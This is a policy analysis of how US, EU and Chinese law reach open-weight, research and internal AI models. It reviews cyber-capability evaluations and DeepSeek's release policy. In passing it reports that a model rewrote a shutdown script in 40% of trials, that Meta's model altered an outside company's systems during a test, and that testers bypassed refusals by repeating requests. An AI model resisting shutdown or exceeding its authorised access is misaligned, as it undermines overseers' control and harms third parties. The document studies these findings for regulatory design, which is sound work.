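The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption has no end date but covers a narrower subject. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the pre-emption targets the three existing state laws. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls under none of these headings. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models,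 like the one New York removed, might survive too.

This pre-emption covers developers of every size, including those the federal safety duties don't cover. California could not require an open-weight company with $200 million in revenue to publish its test results, even if federal law required only a short report from that company.

### What is in force

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Published weights |
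|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | In force | Export of technology, or its release to a foreign national | Excluded, if people may pass them on freely |
| 2023 reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 | Training, or planning to train | Made no difference |
| 2025 rule on weights | Not enforced | Export of closed weights | Excluded |
| June 2026 letters to Anthropic | Withdrawn on 30 June | Foreign access to two models | Not at issue |
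| June 2026 executive order | In force, but voluntary | Government review of new frontier models | Developer may decline |
| Great American AI Act draft | Discussion draft | Training, internal use and deployment | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Training, internal use and deployment | Covered |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Probably design and release | Unknown |

President Trump signed the voluntary order ten days before the first letter to Anthropic. The order can have some practical effect. Mayer Brown describes another developer that, at the government's request, first released its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A developer could hold back its weights in the same way, but it is not required to.

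The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. Bills that the current Congress does not pass lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### The three test cases under federal law

If all three developers are in the United States, the company release is the simplest case under export law. Its licence lets anyone redistribute the weights, so the regulations do not cover them once they are public.

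If the institute's licence lets researchers pass the weights on only to other researchers, Commerce could say that the institute has not published them in the legal sense. This matters little today, because no control specific to model weights appears to be in force and most exports of them would need no export licence, but it would matter if BIS created such a control. A separate exclusion for fundamental research that scientists intend to publish would help the institute, particularly if it employs foreign researchers.

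The internal model is the most exposed to export law. Sending its weights to an office abroad is an export, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California may be a deemed export. Commerce could also send the firm a letter like Anthropic's. But these rules concern who receives the model, so a firm with only American staff could use a dangerous model at home without any contact with BIS.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the institute would not be a frontier developer if it were independent and had no revenue. If it belonged to a university whose revenue counts, it could be a large frontier developer and need a licensed verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a frontier developer in either case, but a large one only if it and its affiliates had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Its training run costs about $280 million, so it would probably only have to publish a short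 report and report incidents.

Under the earlier draft, the company release would also need only the short report, because the company's $200 million in revenue is below the threshold for large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would count as a large developer if, besides the training run's cost of about $420 million, it had spent another $580 million on AI over the same three years, including on staff and earlier models. It would then need a safety framework and a yearly audit. If it had spent less, it could publish the weights without testing them for catastrophic risk, as it can under California's law.

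The firm with the internal model would count as large under the earlier draft because it has $2 billion in revenue. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, it would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI, which is likely for a firm that trains models of this size. It would then have to send the government regular summaries of its internal-use risks, even if it called the work research. If it had spent less, it would still have to report safety incidents, but if none occurred, the government might not learn of the model unless the firm released it.

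## What research institutes and open-weight companies release

The research institutes that publish weights have trained much smaller models than the hypothetical one in the institute release example, and some disclose more about them than the law requires. The open-weight models that matter most for safety come from companies. The best of these trail the leading closed models by roughly three to seven months, and the companies usually disclose less than the institutes do about how they made them.

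### The size of institute models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the Olmo models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre jointly develop the Apertus models. Both groups publish parameter and token counts, so anyone can estimate training compute with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. For the largest Apertus model of September 2025, this gives 6 × 7×10^10 × 1.5×10^13, or 6.3×10^24 operations.

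| Model | Publisher | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1×10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public consortium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 |

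All four models are well above the 10^23 operations in the EU's test for general-purpose models and below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. All are far below the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The institute release would take about 32 times as much computation as Apertus. It is unclear whether a university's free upload is a commercial activity, but these institutes have not yet released a model of that size to which the question would apply. DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released stronger models.

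An institute can also produce a capable model with less computation by starting from a company's weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute with state backing, made its 2025 science model Intern-S1 by training Qwen3 further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. Intern-S1 has 28 billion active parameters, so this further training took roughly 8.4×10^23 operations, or 18% of the computation used to train Qwen3. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

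An institute could give a strong open model much more training in chemistry or biology and stay below the EU's indicative limit. The Commission could still treat the institute as a provider because the model's risk had changed, but probably only after publication.

### What institutes and companies disclose

The Swiss project's latest technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes an unusually complete release. The project releases the weights and the training and evaluation code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Every training dataset is public, and a spreadsheet lists the version the project used. The project also publishes a training-data summary in the European Commission's format and a transparency and copyright document based on the EU's code of practice.

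A free and open-source model of this size would need only the summary and a copyright policy. The project does not claim that its documents satisfy the law, and the model may not qualify for the exemption because people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading it. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms but not general limits on use, so the exemption may depend on what the policy forbids. Without the exemption, the project would also need a representative in the EU, since Switzerland is not a member.

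Companies rarely release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Mozilla's technology chief separately praises the Swiss consortium behind Apertus for releasing its data and training code, so Apertus was presumably not among the sixteen.

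DeepSeek discloses little about its training data. It says that it trained V3 on web pages and e-books, and that it uses public information and data licensed from other companies. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a university index of AI developers, gives it zero for disclosing how it acquires data. In its general account of its models, DeepSeek calls itself "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That description would not exempt it from China's rules on services, because it also runs a public chatbot and sells API access.

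Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose their basic training data. He names no study, sample or method, so the 12% figure is unreliable. Readers can't tell whether it covers a handful of leading models or thousands of small ones, or what counts as "basic".

Even an accurate figure would not show how many developers break EU law. The AI Act's definition of open source requires the weights and information about architecture and use, but not training data, although Cerqueira Da Costa treats the missing data as a failure to meet that definition. The training-data summary is a separate duty, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

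Peer-reviewed research supported by Mozilla assessed developers' training-data summaries and found open-source developers ahead of the large closed companies, according to Tech Policy Press. But *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined how the wider community of publishers on Hugging Face refers to the AI Act, found little reporting on compliance. Publishers who mentioned the Act often claimed in a few sentences to comply with it, or passed responsibility to users, without explaining how they met its requirements.

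Some publishers may wrongly believe that uploading a model to Hugging Face is enough to qualify for the open-source exemption, according to the study. In an earlier study, fewer than half of the models there had a model card. But Hugging Face hosts many small models made by individuals, so these results reveal little about the companies with the strongest models.

### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag as the time between the release of an open model and that of an earlier closed model that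 performs about as well.

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so the "four to seven months" estimate understates how far DeepSeek's model lags on this test. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests and because a model may get stuck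 due to poor long-term planning, not only weak hacking skills.

The models' built-in refusals also achieved little in the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The models differed far more in price than in ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

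AISI did not tune its test set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Its results also cover only hacking, and a four-month lag there is not evidence of how far open models trail in biology.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. The assessment found K3's cyber capabilities better than GLM-5.2's but well below those of the best closed models.

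| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing attack code | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, used to run the attacker's own code | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, shown in the second row, in which an attacker can take over the target. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators took this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker, so most real companies would be harder targets.

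K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3 may therefore be more useful to someone with bad intentions than its scores suggest. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

### Newer estimates of the lag

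Later figures do not show a clear trend, partly because they measure different things. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models on cyber tasks and several other subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI built from cyber tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks for the first public closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index. Mozilla fitted its estimate to data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

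| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Open models generally | 4.4 months |
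| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because 29 days had passed. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Downloadable models therefore probably trail the best existing model by more than any of these figures.

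The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A hospital can use a closed model to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers have an equally capable model without filters. AISI warns that the gap may change, since two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

A model can also be close to the frontier in ability with training compute far below a legal threshold. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion active. Training it would take 6 × 5.5×10^10 operations per token, so it would pass 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3. It would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, more than eight times Qwen3's total.

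Ergo is probably not a frontier model under California or New York law, unless Amazon used a great deal of compute in later stages of training. Yet its weights give anyone a model that scores about as well as the best closed model of June 2026. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so if these laws miss Ergo, the likely reason is the compute threshold rather than the exemption for smaller firms.

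### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's code of practice singles out almost the same four. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first specifically for frontier risks from open weights.

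DeepSeek approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for its chatbot may not be safe enough to publish. Before publishing any weights, the company has to test the model in all four areas without its server-side filters, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test a version of V4-Pro. In November, Concordia reported on whether the model would rewrite a script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to do so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Someone who runs the downloaded weights gets the model without those filters.

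For each risk, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. They then compare its ability with that of the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk and ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking still gets the highest tier for cyberattacks.

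| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of whether the model nears a "red line", stricter safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally |

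For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and prioritise safeguards that still work after publication, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the alternatives as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability.

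Comparing a model with what attackers can already download is reasonable, but it lets the least careful publisher set the standard for L1. If a rival released weights that could help design a pathogen, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model without asking its committee. Running costs also matter to attackers. By AISI's figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable at hacking than GLM-5.2 but cost about one-fortieth as much to run, which could make some attacks worth trying for the first time.

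DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as what it adds to existing models, and a careful evaluator could account for the lower cost in that record. The L3 tier will seldom apply if the company's models remain several months behind. The tier's reference group also changes over time, so a model that is L3 today may be L2 by the spring even if its capabilities stay the same.

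DeepSeek's red-line analysis is the protection that does not depend on other companies' models. ChinaTechNews reports that the analysis relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish it in full for its most capable models. Outsiders may then learn that a safety margin existed but not how large it was.

### What a voluntary policy can replace

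DeepSeek's policy fills part of a gap in regulation. China's Interim Measures probably do not apply to a laboratory that only uploads weights, and the draft export controls would require notice of a release but no safety results. If DeepSeek follows its policy, it will test each model, in the form people will download, before taking an irreversible step. Each model card will also summarise the test results, including those from outside testers, and give the reasons for publishing. California does not require any of this in a smaller developer's transparency report.

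Enforcement is harder to replace with a company's own policy. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the legal, safety, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of them presumably want the model released. DeepSeek keeps its evaluation teams separate from those that manage releases and can invite outside experts, but it chooses the experts and can rewrite the policy. 刘 doubts that such commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but no regulator appears to have comparable power to enforce DeepSeek's policy.

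The policy might still have some legal effect. Chinese courts look for fault in these cases, so someone suing over harm from a model could point to a test that DeepSeek promised and then skipped.

Internal use is another weak point. The approvals cover weights and hosted services, so a model that DeepSeek used only to build its successor would apparently need neither approval. DeepSeek does commit to protecting its models from theft, but this does not address the risk that a powerful model kept in-house escapes the company's control.

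No company's policy binds its competitors, either, and a company can change its own. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but it could handle its next model differently. Governments can supply some of the missing scrutiny by testing models themselves, and they can do it quickly. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while officials hesitated. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, though neither Chinese nor American law required Moonshot to wait for them.

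## Legal designs that reach research and open-weight releases

No rule in force clearly covers all three test cases, and the reason varies by law. The table assumes that each developer is based where the rule applies.

| Rule in force | The institute release | The company release | The internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Probably missed: trigger | Probably missed: trigger | Missed: trigger |
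| China's ethics review | Missed unless the research is in a sensitive area: trigger | The same | The same |
| China's temporary export registration | Probably reached | Probably reached | Missed while the model stays in China: trigger |
| EU AI Act, duties for models | Uncertain: trigger and research exemption | Reached | Uncertain: trigger |
| California's SB 53 | Light duties only, unless its university is large: revenue threshold | Light duties only: revenue threshold | Reached |
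| US export rules | Missed if people may pass the weights on: exemption | Missed: exemption | Missed unless the weights go abroad or to foreign staff: trigger |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follow California's, except that New York exempts academic research at its own accredited universities.

Each gap needs a different remedy. If California replaced its revenue threshold, the firm in the company release would have to assess catastrophic risk. The EU would have to change its trigger, for example by treating any publication of the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as market placement, even if it is non-commercial. China's Interim Measures have no size threshold, so only a different trigger would cover a laboratory that runs no service.

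Legislators have six broad designs to choose from, and they can combine them.

| Design | Institute release | Company release | Internal model | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties from the start of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators, using chip and data-centre records |
| Duties at any release | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone able to run the model |
| Duties on internal use | Only for use before release | Only for use before release | Yes | Examiners, auditors and whistleblowers |
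| Assessment before weights are published | Yes | Yes | No | Government testers or approved assessors |
| Narrower research exemptions | Yes | No change | Yes, if the law covers internal use | Regulators, mainly for scale and access |
| Duties on clouds and repositories | Yes | Yes | Only if the firm rents computing power | The cloud company or repository |

### Duties that start with training

A duty that starts with training applies before the developer has decided whether to sell the model, publish it or keep it in-house. Under such a duty, the developer would tell a regulator how much computation it plans to use, how it will protect the weights and what it will test. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required more than disclosure. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers would have needed safety and security protocols before training began, and a way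 to shut the model down.

Regulators could check such a notice fairly easily. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes training compute as simple to measure and verify. A run the size of the institute's would occupy 100,000 chips for two months, and the chip supplier, data centre operator and electricity company would have records of it.

Operations may become harder to count, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it repeats after a failed run, or spends on an experiment that doesn't improve the model. If models keep learning after release, all the computation used to run them might count as training. A developer close to a threshold would choose the answers that kept it below, so the law has to specify them in advance. It also has to specify whether a developer that builds on someone else's weights must add the original training to its own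 total.

The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes beyond requiring notice and would allow only developers under government oversight to train potentially risky models. Requiring permission before training is hard to justify because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a model's abilities are hardest to judge while it is still training. An official would have little besides the size of the training run on which to base a refusal. A notice requires a few pages of work from the developer and gives the government several weeks to prepare its own tests.

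### Duties at any release

California's definition of "deploy" shows that a release trigger can work without referring to commerce. But once it applies, the institute and the company only have to provide a short description of the model. A stronger law could keep the trigger and require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to test for catastrophic risk.

A law covering open-weight releases would also need an earlier reporting deadline. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the model. That is reasonable for a hosted service, which the developer can switch off, but too late for a model that people can download and keep. A report due 30 days before the model's release would give a regulator time to ask questions.

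Outsiders can check compliance with this design more easily than with the others, because a release is public and anyone with enough chips can repeat the developer's tests on the same weights. A developer would most likely try to avoid the rule by describing the release as access for evaluation, which SB 53 excludes. Legislators could limit that exclusion to named recipients who agree to test the model and not to share it.

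Lawmakers should be wary of basing the duty on the size of a model's audience. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group that the governor set up after the veto, lists the number of commercial users as one possible threshold. Unlike the provider of a hosted service, a developer that publishes weights cannot count its users. By the time the audience was clearly large, the developer would be unable to recall the copies.

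### Duties on internal use

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment. Developers would send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their AI research and how humans oversee it, and would report major changes within four business days.

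Internal models often have no clear date of first use. Regular reports avoid this problem because nobody has to decide when testing became use, or whether a retrained model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers disclose at fixed intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in models they are training, storing or using.

SB 1047 took a stricter approach. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would have barred a developer from using a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The exceptions were for training or evaluating the model and for complying with the law. The firm with the internal model could not have avoided that rule by calling its work research. It would still have had to judge what risk was unreasonable.

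Verification is the main difficulty. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by an auditor with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and developers must publish a redacted version of the report, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had skipped an assessment it promised. But the audit checks compliance with the law, so a company that promised very little could pass.

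ARI would therefore have government examiners judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it. It proposes a standing team for each developer, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. This would cost the government far more than reading quarterly summaries, and it is feasible only because so few companies train models of this size.

### An assessment before weights are published

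A model that is safe as a hosted service may be dangerous once people can download its weights, which is why DeepSeek approves the two kinds of release separately. A law could also require a separate assessment before a developer publishes the weights. Testers would run the model without filters, try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and measure what someone with modest resources could then do with it.

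NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in 2024 that the government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* now calls for mandatory independent review before any laboratory releases a frontier model in the United States. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer can release its model.

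Developers can also widen access in stages. SmarterX describes a plan from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that starts with a monitored API and moves to open weights only if the evidence supports it. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights, and the British and American institutes reported on the model in that time. A law could require such an interval.

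By contrast, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the US voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House has not published, apparently leaves out open-weight models. Mark MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, uses Meta to show why this is odd. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt the newer model from review under the reported exclusion.

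Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that modified copies could make test results for the original model obsolete within days, while users continued to trust the government's apparent approval. This is a good objection to testing only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but it is weaker if testers measure the model's underlying abilities and try the likely modifications themselves. Anyone who later retrains the model heavily on, say, virology data should have to commission a new assessment.

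A mandatory test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Missing the deadline may be acceptable for a hosted service, since the provider can withdraw the model later. Legislators could give testers more time when the developer wants to publish weights, which cannot be withdrawn.

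A dishonest developer might submit one version of a model for testing and publish another. Testers could catch this by recording a digital fingerprint of the file they examined and comparing it with the published file's fingerprint.

### Narrower research exemptions

The EU's research exemption depends on a model's purpose, and New York's depends on the institution and its activity. Neither limits the model's size or who can obtain it. A narrower exemption would require a scientific purpose and either a training run below a fixed size or controlled access to the weights. The access condition would resemble the "controlled conditions" in the EU's chemicals law.

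Suppose the size limit were 10^25 operations. The Swiss model Apertus, at 6.3×10^24, would remain exempt, and its developers could use nearly 60% more computation on their next model without losing the exemption. A project over the limit could keep the exemption if only named researchers used the weights, and only on secure computers. The institute release is 20 times over the limit, so the institute would lose the exemption by offering the weights to everyone. The internal model would fail the purpose test because the firm trained it for its business.

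Regulators can check size and access from records, but they have to judge purpose largely from what the developer says. A company might fund a university project and collect the results afterwards. To address this, the law could end the exemption when a company acquires commercial rights to the model.

An institute could restrict access to a model and still publish parts of it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into components such as computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts. An institute could release its data and training code to everyone and reserve the weights for approved researchers. Other scientists would still find it harder to check results, because few of them could afford to repeat a $280 million training run.

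### Duties on cloud providers and repositories

A developer that never contacts a regulator still needs computing power to train a model and, usually, a website to distribute it. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down computing resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even if it can't see what the customer is training. It could report the largest jobs to a regulator, which would check them against the notices it had received.

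The duty would cover all three test cases if the developers rented their chips. But a firm with $2 billion in revenue may own a data centre, and others could rent abroad or spread a run across several providers. To close these gaps, the law would have to cover private data centres and require cloud companies to report smaller jobs.

Repositories such as Hugging Face could refuse to host a very large model until its developer showed proof of an assessment. A repository can read the number of parameters from the model file, but not the number of training tokens, so it cannot calculate training compute. It would have to rely on the developer's figure and pass suspicious cases to the regulator. The duty should apply only to very large models, because repositories also host many small ones made by individuals.

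MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that a US ban could apply to both Hugging Face and the cloud companies, so criminals would not necessarily find it easy to get the weights or run them. He is probably right about the largest models, which need data-centre hardware. But people can share smaller models directly and run them at home. A repository can do the most good before anyone first uploads a model, because afterwards it can only slow the spread.

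### Regulating developers instead of models

Most of these designs need a threshold, and using training compute as that threshold has a well-known weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes models improve mainly through ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, have undermined that assumption.

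A law could instead be triggered by a model's dangerous abilities. This would address the problem directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities. Their alternative is a law that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a law could also impose duties for that developer's small, efficient models.

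This design covers internal use well. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The danger might come from how the model works with the company's other systems, which rules for single models could miss. A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

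But the $1 billion trigger would miss both open-weight releases. The institute's training run costs about $280 million and the company's about $420 million, so neither developer would qualify without much other spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

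ARI's threshold fits the test cases better. It covers a developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. All three developers meet both conditions at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The institute might not be covered if a government lent it the chips, because it would then have spent very little of its own money. A law could prevent this by counting the market value of donated computing toward the $100 million.

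ARI's test would still miss a developer whose models all stay below 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers that apply if a developer meets either of two conditions, such as training one very large model or spending above a certain amount. If the law then covered all of that developer's models, a small training run would not exempt Amazon from safety duties when it published an efficient model like Ergo.

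### Universities, outside researchers and relocation

The Washington Examiner article objects that large companies can absorb months of legal and testing costs, while research groups cannot. The cost would be serious if the duties began at 10^23 operations, the EU's indicative level for general-purpose models. Duties that began at 10^26 would not affect any of the institute models described earlier, since even Apertus used a sixteenth of that. A university that obtained hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing could reasonably budget for safety tests, or the government could run them for free.

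Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. Closed laboratories would benefit if only their open rivals had to wait for testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from universities and start-ups. Testing open and closed models alike would answer much of Sacks's objection, provided the companies do not choose the tests.

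Fewer open releases would also mean less outside scrutiny, because researchers can inspect downloaded weights in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Legal protection for researchers who test closed models would restore some of that scrutiny. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for such protection, which people who look for flaws in ordinary software already have. This protection would not help researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because they need the weights, which an institute could supply under controlled access. A rule that delays publication for a month of testing would harm science much less than one that prevents publication.

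Relocation is harder to address because a developer could train and publish its model in a country without these duties, and people everywhere could still download it. Most of the capable open-weight models that Hedlin lists are already Chinese, so an American law that applied only to American developers would not cover them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests supplying the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight. This could discourage an American or European laboratory from moving. But it conflicts with denying powerful chips to China altogether, a policy that Amodei and many US officials support. Under that policy, the United States cannot offer a Chinese laboratory chips as a reward for cooperation. MacCarthy would instead make safety testing a condition of access to the American market. That would influence companies that want American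 customers, but not a company that gives its model away and earns nothing in the United States.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest. Until testing is global, national rules can delay some dangerous releases and produce tests that other countries might adopt.

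A related objection is that safety duties are pointless for open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. The comparison is imperfect because the provider of a closed model can close the user's account. The better reply is that being unable to recall a model is a reason to test it before publication.

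### Free speech and licences for weights

In the United States, a developer could argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. The closest precedent concerns encryption. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption algorithm when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the department refused to let him share either the source code or a paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken.

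Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and learn ideas from them as programmers can with source code. A second essay in Lawfare nevertheless argues that language models are close to pure speech because they are models of human expression, though it accepts that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that the First Amendment may protect weights in some situations without invalidating every safety law. This position seems the most likely to survive in court, because weights can both carry information and operate as a tool.

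Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is prudent, since a court might otherwise strike down the whole system if it later decided that weights were speech.

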